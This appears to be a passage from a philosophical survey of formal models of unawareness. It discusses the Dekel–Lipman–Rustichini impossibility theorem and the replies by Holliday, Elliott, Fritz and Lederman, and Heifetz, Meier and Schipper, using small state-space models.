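### Weak necessitation

The first theorem leaves open whether a standard model could allow unawareness by giving up both necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues construct one that does. It has three states, *a*, *b* and *c*. At *c*, the agent is unaware of {c} and of {a, b}, and she knows {a, c} but not Ω.

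They then argue that such a model is unreasonable. If someone is aware that it might rain, she surely knows that if it rains, it rains, whatever else she has failed to think of. In a standard model every tautology expresses Ω, so this becomes the condition that they call *weak necessitation*:

A(E) ⊆ K(Ω), for every event E.

In the example, the agent at *c* is aware of {a, c} but does not know Ω, so the condition fails. Their second theorem shows that the condition must fail in any standard model that satisfies the three axioms, unless an agent who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

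The first three lines of the earlier proof, which also begin this one, show that anyone unaware of E does not know Ω. By weak necessitation, someone who does not know Ω is not aware of any event F. So anyone who is unaware of one event is unaware of all of them. The awareness-consistency principle is used only in the last step, which concludes that someone unaware of every event knows none.

Fritz and Lederman print weak necessitation differently, as the condition that whoever knows something knows Ω, that is, K(E) ⊆ K(Ω). This is too weak for the theorem. A counterexample is a two-state model whose agent never knows anything, is always unaware of Ω and ∅, and is always aware of the other two events. She satisfies the three axioms and the condition as printed, but she is unaware of some events and aware of others. The original condition rules her out because she is aware of something without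 knowing Ω.

Elliott weakens necessitation to require only that whoever is aware of Ω believes it. This still leads to the original condition, because his agents are aware of Ω if they are aware of anything. Stated for knowledge, the weaker version gives A(E) ⊆ A(Ω) ⊆ K(Ω).

### Events that nobody can know

Holliday rejects the second half of Plausibility because some events are unknowable, and the axiom implies that an agent who knows Ω is aware of every event she could never know. If she can never know an event F, then "she does not know F" is true in every state and so expresses Ω. Since she knows Ω, she knows that she does not know F, and by the second half of Plausibility she must be aware of F.

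The best-known unknowable events have the form "E holds, but she does not know it". Ann cannot know that Bob played left and that she does not know it, because knowing the whole would involve knowing that Bob played left. For agents with limited awareness this needs more care, since Ann might know the whole without being aware of the part about Bob. Holliday therefore adds that she is aware of E:

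F = E ∩ A(E) ∩ ¬K(E).

Let E be the event that the firm is committing a sophisticated kind of fraud that the investor has never thought of. Then F is the event that the firm is committing this fraud and the investor is aware of E but does not know E. Holliday's Proposition A.3 shows that the second half of Plausibility would make him aware of F in every state.

1. Suppose he knows F. By factivity F is true, so he is aware of E and does not know E.
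2. F entails E and he is aware of E, so by awareness-restricted monotonicity he knows E. This contradicts the previous step, so K(F) = ∅.
3. ¬K(F) is therefore Ω, and by necessitation he always knows it.
4. By the second half of Plausibility, he is never unaware of F.

It is hard to believe that someone who has never conceived of the fraud must be aware of an event about his own failure to detect it. The argument does not use AU Introspection, KU Introspection or the awareness-consistency principle, so the problem does not come from any of them.

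Holliday replaces Plausibility with an axiom called *Nontrivial Plausibility*:

- U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E).
- If K(E) ≠ ∅, then U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)).

The first clause is the awareness-consistency principle, so the principle still holds in full. The second clause applies only to events that the agent knows in at least one state.

We can test the new axiom with the partial possibilities *o*, *b* and *s*. The possibility *o* leaves open whether the dog barked. Suppose this time that Watson notices the dog if it barks. In *b* he is aware of everything and knows that it barked. In *o* and *s* he is aware only of *o*, and he can rule nothing out.

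| Event | Where Watson knows it | Where he is unaware of it | Where he knows that he does not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω | *o*, *b*, *s* | nowhere | nowhere |
| {*b*} | *b* | *s* | nowhere |
| {*s*} | nowhere | *s* | *o*, *b*, *s* |
| ∅ | nowhere | nowhere | *o*, *b*, *s* |

The row for {*s*} violates the original axiom because in *s*, Watson is unaware of {*s*} and yet knows that he does not know it. Nontrivial Plausibility allows this because he never knows {*s*}. AU Introspection, KU Introspection and necessitation all hold, and Watson is still unaware of the barking in *s*.

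There is a reason for the exception besides saving the model. Anyone can think of Ω in countless ways, but an event that holds in only some states is harder to pick out by accident, so a person who can think of the event that she does not know E usually thinks of it under that description. Holliday doubts that even the weaker axiom holds in every case, because a person can think of an event without thinking of it in terms of anyone's knowledge.

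Dekel and colleagues might reply that they never assumed anything about knowing tautologies. They say it is hard to tell whether someone knows "*p* implies *p*" when she has no idea what *p* is, and that their proof does not depend on the answer. But if F is unknowable, the second half of Plausibility means that anyone unaware of F does not know Ω. A theorist who thinks people can know Ω in some other way has no reason to accept this.

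### Knowledge and belief

Elliott also rejects the second half of Plausibility for knowledge, and he uses the awareness-consistency principle in his argument. As we saw, the principle, factivity and AU Introspection together imply that nobody can know that she is unaware of a given event. Anyone who accepts all three must therefore accept that some events are unknowable, and such events count against the second half.

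Elliott concludes that accepting AU Introspection is a reason to give up the second half of Plausibility, but not the other way round, even though the two axioms rest on the same intuition. Events of which an agent could never be aware would be a problem for AU Introspection, but the second half of Plausibility does not imply that there are any.

He also gives simpler examples of unknowable events. One is the event that there are no beliefs, which nobody can know if knowing something involves believing it. The event that someone does not know that there are no beliefs is therefore Ω. By the second half of Plausibility, any animal that knows Ω would have to be able to think about beliefs, but an animal can have beliefs without being able to think about them.

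For belief, Elliott instead rejects KU Introspection, which becomes the claim that nobody ever believes that she is unaware of a particular event. If she is unaware of the event, the claim follows from AU Introspection and the awareness-consistency principle for belief. If she is aware of it, the claim is that she cannot falsely believe that she is unaware of it. Factivity guarantees this for knowledge, but people can have false beliefs about their own minds.

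In Elliott's example, Iggy talks at length to philosophers and psychologists and becomes an error theorist about everyday psychology. He thinks all talk of believing or being aware of propositions belongs to an outdated and false theory. He has thought hard about his position, so he is aware of the proposition that he does not believe everyday psychology is accurate. But he believes he is not aware of it, because he believes nobody is aware of any proposition.

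Elliott gives a three-state model to show that unawareness is possible without KU Introspection. In state 1, the agent can distinguish state 1 from the others but not state 2 from state 3, and she wrongly believes {2, 3}. In state 2 she is aware only of Ω and ∅, and in state 3 she is aware of every event. In both states she believes only Ω.

The model does not show what Elliott wants it to. The agent never believes {2}, so the event that she does not believe it is Ω, which she does believe. In state 1 she is therefore unaware of {2} while believing that she does not believe it, which violates the second half of Plausibility. Elliott's proof overlooks events that the agent never believes. We could have foreseen a failure from the 1998 theorem. The agent never believes that she is unaware of anything, so KU Introspection holds in the model. AU Introspection and necessitation also hold, so some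 other condition has to fail.

A different model with three states succeeds.

| State | Events she is aware of | Events she believes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅, {1, 2}, {3}, Ω | Ω |
| 2 | all eight | {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, Ω |
| 3 | all eight | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, Ω |

She is unaware of {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} in state 1, and she is never unaware of anything else. Let E be any of these four events. The event that she is unaware of E is {1}, and she is unaware of {1} in state 1, so AU Introspection holds. The second half of Plausibility holds because she believes E in some state, so the event that she does not believe E is not Ω, and Ω is all she believes in state 1. The awareness-consistency principle for belief also holds, since she is aware of everything she believes.

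Only KU Introspection fails. In state 3 she believes that she is in state 1, so she believes that she is unaware of {2}, although she is aware of every event. She also believes {1} while believing that she does not believe it. This combination is strange, but an error theorist about belief would hold such a view. For people who are never wrong about their own beliefs, Holliday's nuclear weapon example remains a problem for the second half of Plausibility.

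### Giving up AU Introspection

Fukuda's *Unawareness without AU Introspection* (2021) instead keeps both halves of Plausibility and gives up AU Introspection, which allows unawareness in a single state space where necessitation holds. This approach does not logically require any change to the awareness-consistency principle. Schipper also mentions a later elaboration of the impossibility results, a 2012 note by Chen, Ely and Luo that compares AU Introspection with negative introspection.

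Dekel and colleagues consider a failure of AU Introspection absurd, and illustrate this with their enlarged story about Watson. In state *a* a man breaks in and the dog barks, in *b* a dog breaks in and the cat howls, and in *c* there is no intruder and Watson learns nothing. If unawareness means not knowing at every level, then in *c* he is unaware of {a}, the event of a human intruder. The event that he is unaware of {a} is {c}, and he is aware of {c}. They find it "completely unreasonable" that he is aware of precisely which event he is unaware of.

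But {c} is also the event that there was no intruder. Watson is aware of {c} and of its negation {a, b}, so he can distinguish an intruder from no intruder, though not a man from a dog. That he can think nobody broke in sounds absurd only if we describe that event as his own unawareness, and he need not have that description in mind.

The example depends on a model so small that the two descriptions describe the same event. Elliott considers whether this could also happen in reality. Suppose that being aware that skirnobs are poisonous is the same as being in a certain brain state, and that Iggy is a neuroscientist who can think about this brain state but not about skirnobs. When he thinks that he is not in that state, he entertains the event that he is unaware of the proposition about skirnobs.

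The case works only on the metaphysical conception of content, because nobody could discover by reasoning alone that the brain state and the awareness are the same. It may fail even on that conception. Many who hold it think that what a thought is about depends on its causal links to the world. If they are right, the relevant state would involve skirnobs as well as neurons, and Iggy might be unable to represent it without representing skirnobs.

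AU Introspection would fail more simply if there were some event of which Iggy could never be aware. He would be unaware of it in every state, so the event that he is unaware of it would be Ω, and he is aware of Ω. A possible example is what it is like to be a bat, which perhaps no human being could ever grasp. Elliott doubts that this example works, because it assumes that Iggy is necessarily human, that human brains necessarily have this limit, and that what it is like to be a bat is something a proposition can express.

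Rathke observes that the 2024 proposal avoids the theorem's conclusion in two ways. When the agent knows Ω but is unaware of {a}, AU Introspection fails. When she is aware of nothing, AU Introspection holds, but she does not know Ω.

### States that represent real situations

Dekel and colleagues attribute their result to two assumptions. The first is that an agent's attitude to a sentence depends only on the states in which the sentence is true. The second, which they call "real states", is that every state settles every sentence and makes every tautology true. They think it at least as natural to drop the second assumption, because a standard model uses the same states as both the theorist's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. An agent who has never thought of something should have less complete descriptions than the theorist's.

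Their own alternative has a real state *a* and a *subjective* state *b*, which represents the world as the agent sees it. When the real state is *a*, she thinks it is *b*. A sentence can be true at *b*, false at *b* or neither. She knows a sentence if it is true at *b*, and she is unaware of it if it is neither true nor false there. Versions of all their axioms hold in this model, including necessitation and the awareness-consistency principle.

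Fritz and Lederman agree that some states are in a model only to specify what the agent knows, but conclude that if a law of logic may fail at such states, the axioms about unawareness may fail there instead. They draw an analogy with a theorist who wants to describe rational people who doubt each other's rationality. The theorist's model must include states in which these people are irrational, although the theorist never predicts that they will be.

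They also argue that the axioms themselves give a reason to include such states. If an agent is unaware of E, then she does not know that she does not know U(E), by AU Introspection and the second half of Plausibility. When an agent does not know an event, theorists normally include a state that she considers possible and in which the event is false. So there must be a state in which she *does* know that she is unaware of E, which contradicts KU Introspection.

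In their four-state example, the agent is aware of {2, 3} only at state 4, so U({2, 3}) = {1, 2, 3}. She knows {1, 2, 3} at states 2 and 3, where she has ruled out every other state. The event that she does not know {1, 2, 3} is therefore {1, 4}, not Ω, and at state 1, where she has ruled out nothing, she does not know {1, 4}. All three axioms hold at state 1, but the proof fails at its third line. At state 1 she even knows that she is unaware of something, because this is true in every state, but there is no particular event that she knows she is unaware of.

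The awareness-consistency principle matters only for this reply. At state 2 she knows that she is unaware of {2, 3}, but she is not aware of this fact, so the principle fails there. Defining knowledge as information plus awareness would not repair this, because she would then never know {1, 2, 3}. The event that she does not know it would be Ω, and the second half of Plausibility would fail at state 1. In general, if factive knowledge violates KU Introspection at some state, either AU Introspection or the principle must fail at that state. So Fritz and Lederman can keep the principle at the states that describe real situations, but in this example it must then fail at other states.

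This is not a problem for Fritz and Lederman in the case of attention, since they think the principle is false there anyway. But if the principle is true by definition, as Elliott holds for the conceptual sense, it is odd that a perfect reasoner cannot rule out a state in which she violates it. Fritz and Lederman would answer that the state need not represent anything she could imagine, because its only role is to specify what she knows at state 1. This use of the model is consistent, but it gives up the natural reading of the states in P(ω) as ways things could be.

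### Contradictions with different vocabularies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper avoid the theorem by using several state spaces. Their model satisfies AU Introspection and both halves of Plausibility, including the awareness-consistency principle. No one knows, in any state, that she is unaware of a given event. But as Schipper notes, the "real states" assumption fails, because the negation of an event is no longer its complement.

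This changes the four-line proof. K(U(E)) still holds in no state, but it is the contradiction in the vocabulary of E, not one shared by all vocabularies. Its negation is Ω_E, the trivial event in the same vocabulary, so the third line ends with ¬K(Ω_E). In this model, knowing Ω_E is the same as being aware of E, so ¬K(Ω_E) is U(E). The proof therefore shows only that U(E) ⊆ U(E), not that U(E) is empty.

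In the story of the dog, for instance, Watson never knows that he is unaware of the barking. The event that he does not know this is therefore {*b*, *s*}, which is also the event that the dog barked or did not bark. He does not know that event either.

Holliday counts the model as violating KU Introspection, because K(U(E)) is not the single contradiction that the axiom requires. Holliday reports the reply that this violation is only technical and that the model preserves the axiom's intent. But the violation is more than technical, Holliday answers, because the model has to abandon the classical view that events form a Boolean algebra.

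Both sides have a point. Dekel and colleagues wanted KU Introspection to express that nobody knows of a particular event that she is unaware of it, and this remains true in the model. But it no longer follows there from "this never happens" that "its negation is the event that everyone knows". Holliday keeps that step, and on his view Watson knows that he does not know about his own unawareness, since this is only the trivial event. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper deny that Watson knows this, since for them the event is partly about a dog that he has not thought of.
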